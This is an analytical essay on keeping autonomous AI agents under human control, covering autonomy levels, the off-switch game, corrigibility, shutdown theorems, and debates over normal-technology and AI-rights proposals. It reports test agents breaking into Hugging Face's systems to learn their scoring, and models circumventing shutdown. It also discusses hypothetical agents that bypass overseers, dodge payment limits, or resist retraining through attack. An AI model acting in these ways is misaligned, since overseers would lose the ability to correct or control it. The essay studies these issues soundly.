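Nobody should be responsible for something they have no authority over, or have authority over something they cannot control. A finance manager who checks an agent's payment requests needs the authority to refuse a payment, pause the agent and tighten its permissions. She also needs enough time to check each request properly. If that takes four minutes, she can check 120 requests in an eight-hour day. If she gets 200, the company cannot reasonably hold her responsible for the other 80. It could slow the agent down, hire another checker or let the agent make more payments alone. Whoever chose the last option would take on responsibility for those payments.

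Finally, there must be *explicit links*, in both directions, between the system's actions and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. When the finance director proposes raising the weekly limit to €20,000, the software could show him which of last month's payments would have gone out unchecked, and ask him to sign. If money later goes missing, the records must let auditors see who set the limit, who approved the payment and what they knew at the time. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, lists the minimum records to keep, including the agent's identity, the steps of its plan, the tools it used, any approvals and the result.

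Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at these properties through discussion among engineers, philosophers, designers and others, and did not test whether systems that have them do less harm. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and do not specify how much of each is enough. Payments are also a fairly easy case, because sums of money are simple to limit and record. Permissions would be much harder to write for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, since a damaging promise may not involve a specific sum.

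### Choosing the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is then a design choice, and a more capable agent need not have more of it. Feng and colleagues describe five levels, each named after the user's role. The furniture maker could run the same AI model with the same tools at every level:

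- **Operator:** a clerk decides what to pay and when, and the agent helps when she asks it to.
- **Collaborator:** the clerk and the agent divide the invoices between them, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and makes the payments, but asks her for advice, such as which suppliers can wait. She can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on a consequential payment.
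- **Observer:** she can read the log and use an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise influence the agent.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this account with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable. The two accounts are compatible because capability limits how much autonomy an agent can use well, and developers decide how much of that autonomy to allow. But competition may limit their choice, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

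Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which they treat as the capacity to form and carry out intentions. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes "agency sliders" that would measure and adjust agency through a model's internal representations. If they worked, developers could reduce agency without relying on the model's outputs, which might be deceptive.

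The approver's role is the most likely to give a false impression of control. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent users from approving everything without thinking, how an agent can tell which actions are consequential, and how a misaligned agent might exploit an inattentive user. They also point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

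Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without a user, then gradually add more help until it succeeded often enough. This test may not separate autonomy from capability, although Feng and colleagues want to keep them apart. An agent that fails alone because it is incompetent could get the same rating as a highly capable one that stops because its developers built it to wait for approval.

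### Matching control to risk

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, combine much of this work. They argue that people have meaningful control only if they understand a system's decisions, can intervene effectively and can trace responsibility for what it does. They want developers to treat controllability as a prerequisite, and they would match a system's authority to the risk. An AI system could decide low-risk routine matters alone, make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and only assist people where the risk is high.

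This rule is too simple. An airbag that opens at the wrong moment can kill, but Shneiderman is right that nobody has time to approve each opening. People control airbags earlier, by testing the design and deciding whether to install it. Small risks can also add up. Each of the four payments to the timber supplier was within the company's limit for low-risk payments, but their total exceeded it.

Liu and Xu acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that highly autonomous systems tend to work faster than people can react. Effective supervision may therefore require slowing these systems down or narrowing what they decide, which takes away some of the benefit of using them. In one of their examples, an online shop's software updates its pricing strategy every hour, while managers review it at most once a day. Adding tools to monitor or explain a complex system may not help, because people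 may not understand those tools either. Liu and Xu thus concede much of the trade-off that Shneiderman denies, at least for systems much faster than people.

### When the system knows more than its overseer

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid explains that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. They should also have a source of knowledge independent of the system. For example, a judge who receives a recommended sentence from a computer can look up the case law. Without such a source, people may simply click "OK", and their control may be illusory.

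Suppose the furniture maker's agent becomes better at finance than anyone in the company. It predicts a shortage of oak and recommends paying a foreign supplier €2 million in advance. The finance manager has a week to decide, full authority to refuse and a clear explanation from the agent. But if she can check the forecast only by asking the agent more questions, she has no good way to tell whether it is right. She could refuse everything she cannot check, but the company would lose much of the benefit of such a capable agent. She could ask another AI system, but she would need a reason to trust that one.

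Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for users to understand, involving them may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. In such cases, the argument for keeping a person in charge would have to rest on something other than better average results, such as the need for someone to be answerable or the chance of preventing a rare disaster.

McDermid proposes exercising control earlier, through the decision to deploy the system. Some systems can have an automatic off switch, like the one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Others must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car might do this in less than a minute by pulling over, but a ship might need several days to get to port. McDermid thinks some form of human control is always possible, but the less people can intervene, the more evidence they need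 beforehand that the system will behave acceptably.

That answer assumes that people can specify in advance what would be dangerous. A simple program can check a share price, but no comparable number shows whether a company is becoming unable to manage without its agent. The answer also assumes that the safeguards will work against a system that is better than its designers at finding ways around them. A weekly payment limit can contain an agent that makes mistakes, but an agent trying to avoid the limit might open a second supplier account that nobody thought to forbid. The company therefore also needs some reason to expect that the agent will not try to avoid the limit.

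## The case for machines designed to defer to people

A payment limit or a locked door works as long as the machine cannot get round it or has no reason to try. As the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem*, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no information about people's ability to shut it down and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. If an agent has that information and can interfere with its off switch, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. Some AI researchers therefore hope to give machines a reason to accept correction, or at least to remove any reason to resist it.

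### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, who imagined the machine that gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer, thinks designers are wrong to build machines that look for the best way to achieve a fixed objective. He calls this approach the standard model. He would instead have machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, as Wright and Sparks (2023) explain in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*.

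Such a machine would treat the instruction "cure cancer as quickly as possible" as a clue to what people want, so it would have a reason to ask before infecting anyone. It would also have a reason to let somebody switch it off, because they might know of an objection it had missed.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell (2016), modelled the claim about the off switch mathematically. The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

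Suppose the furniture maker's agent has found a large quantity of oak at a good price. It estimates a 90% chance that the directors want to keep making oak furniture, which would make the purchase worth +10 to the company, and a 10% chance that they plan to stop, which would make it worth −20. The finance manager knows which is true.

| Agent's choice | Directors want oak (90%) | Directors do not (10%) | Average |
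|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a manager who is always right | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is best because the manager allows the purchase if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If $U$ is the value of the action and the person always judges it correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

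$$\Delta=\min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

In this example, the agent would lose a benefit of 9 by switching itself off and would risk a harm of 2 by acting. Waiting is better by the smaller of the two, which is 2. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might be good but might also be bad.

Real managers make mistakes. If this one errs with probability $e$, whatever the directors want, waiting yields

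$$0.9\times10(1-e)-0.1\times20e=9-11e.$$

Waiting beats buying at once only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If $e$ is 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields 3.5, half of what the agent could get by buying at once. The agent benefits from waiting only because her decision gives it information about what the company wants.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. If she is overcautious, never allowing a bad purchase but blocking a good one a quarter of the time, waiting yields 6.75 and acting yields 7, so the agent does better by bypassing her. If she is careless and approves everything without reading it, waiting also yields 7, so the agent has no reason to bypass her, but she provides no protection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

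An agent that is certain the purchase is good expects 10 from acting and $10(1-e)$ from waiting. Deferring to the manager therefore lowers its expected payoff by $10e$, which is zero only if the manager never makes mistakes. The incentive to defer weakens well before the agent reaches certainty. If the agent's confidence rises from 90% to 99%, the error rate at which it should stop waiting falls from about 18% to about 2%. This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a machine has less reason to defer to people as it learns what they want.

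Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. But if a machine were far more capable than people, it might judge that most adults are in much the same position as the toddler.

Designers cannot solve this by making the machine doubt everything, since it would then ask about every box of screws. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn from them what the directors want, and then decide about the oak.

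### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

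| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. The old code does little harm on either system, so asking about it mainly gives the user a chance to block it when it would have worked. Even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

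The assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then approve only matching code, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the best assistant defer *less*. An agent that has read 10,000 supplier contracts cannot pass on everything it knows to a busy manager, so limited communication is the realistic case.

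### Corrigibility and Carey's objection

People need an off switch most when they have designed the machine wrongly, but the off-switch game assumes that they designed it correctly. In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and three colleagues described corrigibility, a property intended to hold despite such mistakes. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it some reason to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to defeat every attempt to fire them.

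Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions that Soares and his colleagues set. A corrigible system must:

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a machine's uncertainty about people's preferences does not guarantee that it will defer to them. In his example, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe alternative is worth +1. The programmer may also have made a sign error, with 10% probability, in which case the machine values the bad outcome at +54.

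The faulty machine is still uncertain what the person prefers, but it rates the risky action above the safe one whatever her preference is, so her order to stop gives it no reason to stop. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, causing an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases.

Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers add a rule that the machine always shuts down when told to, the person can get an average of 0.9, but the machine may be able to avoid situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. A reward exactly equal to what it expected to get by continuing removes its reason to resist once it reaches the button. However, even a slight benefit from avoiding the button, such as being able to reuse its parts, is then enough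 to make the machine avoid it.

Carey would rather depend on one small, verified component than on the machine having an accurate model of everything that matters. He seems right, since a shutdown button is meant to protect against design errors and so should not require an error-free design. Uncertainty could still make a well-built machine easier to correct in ordinary use.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

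Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why these requirements are hard to combine.

The first theorem applies to an agent that can make someone more or less likely to press the button, or leave the button alone. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it, and try to cause the press if it prefers what would happen with it. The main assumptions are that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and does not object to tampering as such.

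This result would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers to discover more of them. It might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run before shutdown or a long run. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one. Since it prefers four facts to three, it must also prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

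According to the third theorem, a patient agent, meaning one willing to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, will in some cases accept a loss to control the button. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. Designers want patient agents because an agent that cared only about its next step would be nearly useless.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that prefers to keep working may likewise stop when someone asks, because the request suggests that continuing is dangerous or because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. As with power-seeking, he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, in this case that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning that it is about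 to destroy humanity. In his view, experiments in which current models circumvented a shutdown do not settle this, because nothing catastrophic was at stake.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that agents would ignore such a warning. But his answer assumes that the agent interprets the request correctly and cares about it, and this assumption fails for Carey's faulty machine. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that designers could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough, since they understand so little about what training produces.

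### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proposes dropping an assumption behind the second theorem, that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. His agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four whether the runs were long or short, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the long run if one fact were added to it, while Thornley's would still have no preference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that such an agent would not sacrifice anything to extend its run by avoiding shutdown.

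Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents this way in small grid games. The agents collected coins and could press a button that gave them more time. The training encouraged them to choose each available length equally often, and the researchers scored this with

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the probability that the agent ends up with a run of length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents were close to the maximum, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

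Thorstad thinks neutral agents give up too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collects every coin available in each run. Cullen and her colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

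This drawback arises only where the agent can choose how long it runs. If the furniture maker switches its agent off at six every evening and the agent cannot change that, neutrality has no drawback. It could be a serious one in a long project where the agent ought to ask for another week. Also, an agent that is neutral in a grid game may not be neutral when it plans over months.

*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for modifying any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown without preventing or causing it, and an extension covers new agents that the machine creates. Unlike Russell's proposal, the method does not need a machine that already tries to do what people want, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a separate reward that is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it does not, and proves exact corrigibility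 for a single step, though guarantees over longer periods are harder. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning the wrong lesson, but that the proof covers only particular algorithms and holds only in the long run.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A robot may happen to make excellent chairs even though it ignores its operators. Corrigibility lets people correct a mistake, but they have to notice it first, so a robot that stops whenever someone tells it to may already have ruined a hundred chairs.

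### Whether a truly autonomous machine must be ethical

All these proposals assume that a machine left to itself might behave badly. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, deny this, at least for machines that are autonomous as Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy defines the term. They say most AI researchers confuse autonomy with independence from human control.

Hooker and Kim argue that an agent acts autonomously only if coherent reasons can explain what it does. Reasons that justify an action for one agent must also justify it for any other agent to whom they apply. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient would therefore have to accept everyone doing the same, but then nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. Similarly, they argue, an agent cannot coherently interfere with other agents' plans, because it would be endorsing interference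 with its own. A machine that oppressed people would thus be independent but not truly autonomous.

This does not make independent machines less dangerous. Hooker and Kim say that a mosquito does not act in their sense, because it has no reasons, but mosquitoes still spread malaria. They would agree that the danger remains, because they advise making sure that independent machines are also truly autonomous. They do not claim that anyone can or should build truly autonomous machines. Wright and Sparks doubt that machines will ever have the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

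Wheeler discusses a different account of autonomy, taken from the philosopher Margaret Boden, which is based on how far a system controls itself and does not require it to be ethical. A machine is more autonomous in this sense if its own experience shapes its behaviour, if it generates the mechanisms that direct that behaviour, and if it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

It would also be hard to check a machine's reasons. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance that uses its siren to save time when there is no emergency. This policy fails the test because other motorists would ignore sirens if every ambulance driver did the same. But designers could split the policy into many narrow rules, each for one route at one time of day, and every rule would pass. The test works only on the machine's real, general reason, which may be difficult to find in a neural network.

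Even a machine that passed might not defer to people. Hooker and Kim allow an agent to use force that prevents only unethical behaviour, so a robot may grab the arm of someone stealing a phone. By the same reasoning, it might resist a shutdown that its owner ordered to hide a crime. People might welcome that, but they could not correct the robot if its moral judgement were mistaken. If the robot counts as an agent, switching it off might even be wrong, because that would interfere with its plans.

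Wright and Sparks think Russell should have gone further and designed machines to judge for themselves which ends are good, because people sometimes want bad things. This is a fair objection to pure deference, since a fully deferential machine would help a criminal. But the more a machine relies on its own judgement of what is good, the less reason it has to give way when people disagree with it. Until people can test a machine's moral judgement, it seems safer for them to keep the power to overrule it.

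### Whether a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would be our master. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will. On this view, a slave whose owner never gives an order is still unfree. A superintelligent machine that could overrule humanity whenever it chose would have the same kind of power, so making it kinder would not make people free.

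One reply is that a corrigible machine would not be a master, because people could overrule it. This reply is stronger for a switch that the machine cannot disable than for the off-switch game. The agent buying oak waits for the manager because it expects a better result, and stops waiting once it estimates that she is wrong more than 18% of the time. People would depend on the machine continuing to rate their judgement as reliable, which is close to what Sparrow objects to. A secure switch avoids that dependence, but whoever holds it might dominate everyone else.

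Another reply is that a kind master may be better than the alternatives. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to end disease, or to protect humanity from a worse machine, might accept the loss of freedom. Republicans also accept some power to interfere, such as a government's, if citizens can control it. But citizens can vote a government out, while people who handed power to a superintelligent machine might be unable to take it back. Their descendants would also have to live with a choice they never made.

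Deferring to people's preferences is also not enough if a machine can change them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even a system that does what people intend can gradually reduce their control over their future. In simple simulations, they found that AI agents could drastically change people's goals even when the AI's influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were far simpler than real ones, so the figures are little guide to how quickly this might happen. But the off-switch game leaves the problem out entirely, because it treats the person's preferences as fixed. A manager who has followed an agent's advice for five years may come to want whatever it recommends, and so have no wish to switch it off even though she still can.

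Mitelut and colleagues would make preserving people's agency a separate goal. They also suggest fixed limits on how much an AI system may influence people's values. Designers would then need a way to distinguish such influence from good advice, which also changes what people want.

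## The case that the threat or the remedy is misconceived

Machines that defer to people are worth designing if machines might one day be able to resist them. Some critics, including Harper, Cooke and Cummings, think such resistance is unlikely or far off. Others accept the danger but think one-sided limits on machines would give them more reason to fight.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its main effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

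They distinguish inventing a method, developing products that use it, and getting people to adopt the products. The last two stages can be very slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

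Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

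If this pattern holds, people will have time to learn from small failures, which Carlsmith thought would lower the risk. But the pattern fits some industries better than others. Programmers took up coding agents within a few years because they didn't have to rebuild factories first. The average speed of adoption also matters less if one careless company could cause a catastrophe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes both the slow diffusion of advanced AI and the idea that progress has strict speed limits. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may well be so but doesn't count against its arguments.

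### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument would hold even if AI methods improved very quickly. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between a machine and people who use AI, rather than people without it.

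People who fear superintelligence mostly expect capable machines to become powerful, and so try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable machines from gaining much power. The furniture maker's agent, for instance, might be better at finance than anyone in the company but unable to pay any supplier more than €5,000 a week.

A very persuasive machine might convince people to let it past such a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, because people already perform close to the best possible level. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.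 This makes it harder to believe that people are near the limit of persuasion in general, but it doesn't refute the narrower prediction about acting against one's own interests, since people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus.

A more serious difficulty is that people may hand over power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. But the same motive gives a company reason to trust an agent that works well with more money and less supervision, and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes about through such agents.

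Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem, which regulators solved in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that neither markets nor regulators have worked well for social media, where it is hard to attribute a particular harm to a particular product. Gradual disempowerment seems closer to the social media case, because no single decision to delegate would cause it and so no company would lose a licence over it.

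### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because nobody could find out by further observation whether it will happen in the next ten years.

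Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine which takes its instructions too literally would ever get much authority. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible runs through traffic and steals them, its owners will switch it off long before they let it run a factory. A machine might behave well only while people are testing it, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, and better AI helps them detect deception.

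The distinction between kinds of uncertainty is useful, but it doesn't show that speculative risks deserve less attention. A 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to keep watching the asteroid. It would also have been a reason to start preparing if building a deflection mission took longer than making the measurements. The AI Futures Project therefore objects to labelling a class of risks speculative and then giving it low priority.

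An incident in July 2026 counts partly for and partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which came out more than a year earlier. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, but these agents harmed an outside company while their developer was still testing them. However, the agents needed a way out of the test, and closing it off is the sort of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

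### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can build powerful AI, such as licences, export controls on chips, and bans on releasing models for public download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training a given model keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If only a few companies could build models, thousands of products would depend on the same ones and share their flaws. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They don't accept estimates like Carlsmith's as a justification, because nobody has the record of similar events or the precise model needed to calculate the probability.

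They would rather have governments prepare society to absorb shocks. The best defence against a machine that writes fraudulent emails, for example, is better email filtering, which also stops human fraudsters. This approach is compatible with many constraints on machines:

- giving a system access only to what its task requires
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold
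- audits, monitoring and actions that people can reverse
- safety regulation for particular industries
- compulsory reporting of incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

They don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. Their argument doesn't cover military AI. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes either.

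Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their policies, such as promoting openly available models, could make a superintelligent machine harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it may be too late to change course on open models by the time the evidence arrives. Limits on access and compulsory incident reports don't have this problem, and people on both sides can support them.

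### Responsibility and drives

In her 2026 talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI ethics, objects to the way people describe these machines. She thinks companies often use AI to blur accountability. If a payments agent cheats a supplier, a company that says "the agent decided" draws attention away from the people who built the agent, installed it and set its limits. She suspects that robots which determine their own behaviour are a myth that comes from seeing machines as people. She also points out that chatbots use the same model for vast numbers of users, with a little stored information for each, and calls this "by no means autonomous".

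She also reports a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot more transparent helped people understand it and made it seem less autonomous. This supports her view that mystery encourages people to see machines as independent agents, though how autonomous a robot seems is weak evidence of what it can do.

Bryson is right that machines don't remove anyone's responsibility, but people can be responsible for something they can't control, as a zoo is for an escaped tiger. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system that doesn't surpass people at everything may still be hard to control if companies deploy it widely or connect it to important decisions. Bryson's argument is better understood as a case for imposing rules on the companies. She supports the European Union's rules on data, online platforms, competition and AI, and would require anyone who builds AI to follow sound engineering practice.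 She gave the talk before the July incident, but her argument applies to it directly because OpenAI set up the test.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a drive to survive or dominate. Evolution gave people such drives because their ancestors had to compete to survive and reproduce, and engineers don't need to build them into machines. Stuart Russell's answer relies on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a survival instinct.

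LeCun and Russell can both be right, because LeCun's claim is about what intelligence includes and Russell's is about what a task may require. The technical objections to instrumental convergence apply to Russell's claim but not to LeCun's. METR's account of the July incident suggests that a machine can do harm without the drives LeCun had in mind, since the agents seem to have been looking for information about their test rather than seeking survival or power.

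LeCun would still accept some constraints. He has proposed machines that must satisfy built-in safety objectives whenever they plan an action, and he favours regulating the uses of AI over regulating research. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is about how capable such models can become, and the damage the July agents did doesn't show whether he is right.

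### Whether the warnings distract

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the assumptions behind existential warnings and concluded that such speculation hinders the regulation of harms AI causes now. They want people to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions use AI. A legislature has limited time, so hearings about extinction could crowd out a law on, say, automated decisions about welfare payments.

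Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. So the charge seems wrong about public opinion, at least in the short run. The experiments didn't measure how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, where the charge is more plausible.

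### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the threat seriously but reject one-sided control as the answer. They consider misaligned systems of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could also lose a fight. They think people can switch off weaker systems, and that much stronger ones might need nothing from people.

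The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can expect this and expect the police and the courts to back the company, so it has a reason to act against people in general. In the table, "attack" means permanently disabling the other side, which for people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The system's payoff comes first in each pair.

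| | People attack | People leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The same holds for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to attack.

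A right not to be deleted might seem to solve the problem. People could then still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. Let $V$ be what people gain by attacking an AI that doesn't fight back, and let $r$ be the part of this that the right transfers to the AI. The AI obeys, and people still prefer using it to leaving it alone, only if

$$r>1000 \quad\text{and}\quad V-r>3000.$$

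Both conditions can hold only if $V$ is more than 4,000. If $V$ is 5,000, for example, a transfer of 1,500 works. One odd effect of the right, even when it works, is that the AI would do better by attacking people if they became kinder and left it alone. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the AI would trust such a right, because people would benefit from withdrawing it later.

They therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court to enforce the deal, each side would gain by taking what it was owed and giving nothing back. If a court can enforce it, cheating is worth only 2, less than the 3 each side gets from an honest trade. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.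 A treaty not to fight wouldn't work the same way, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

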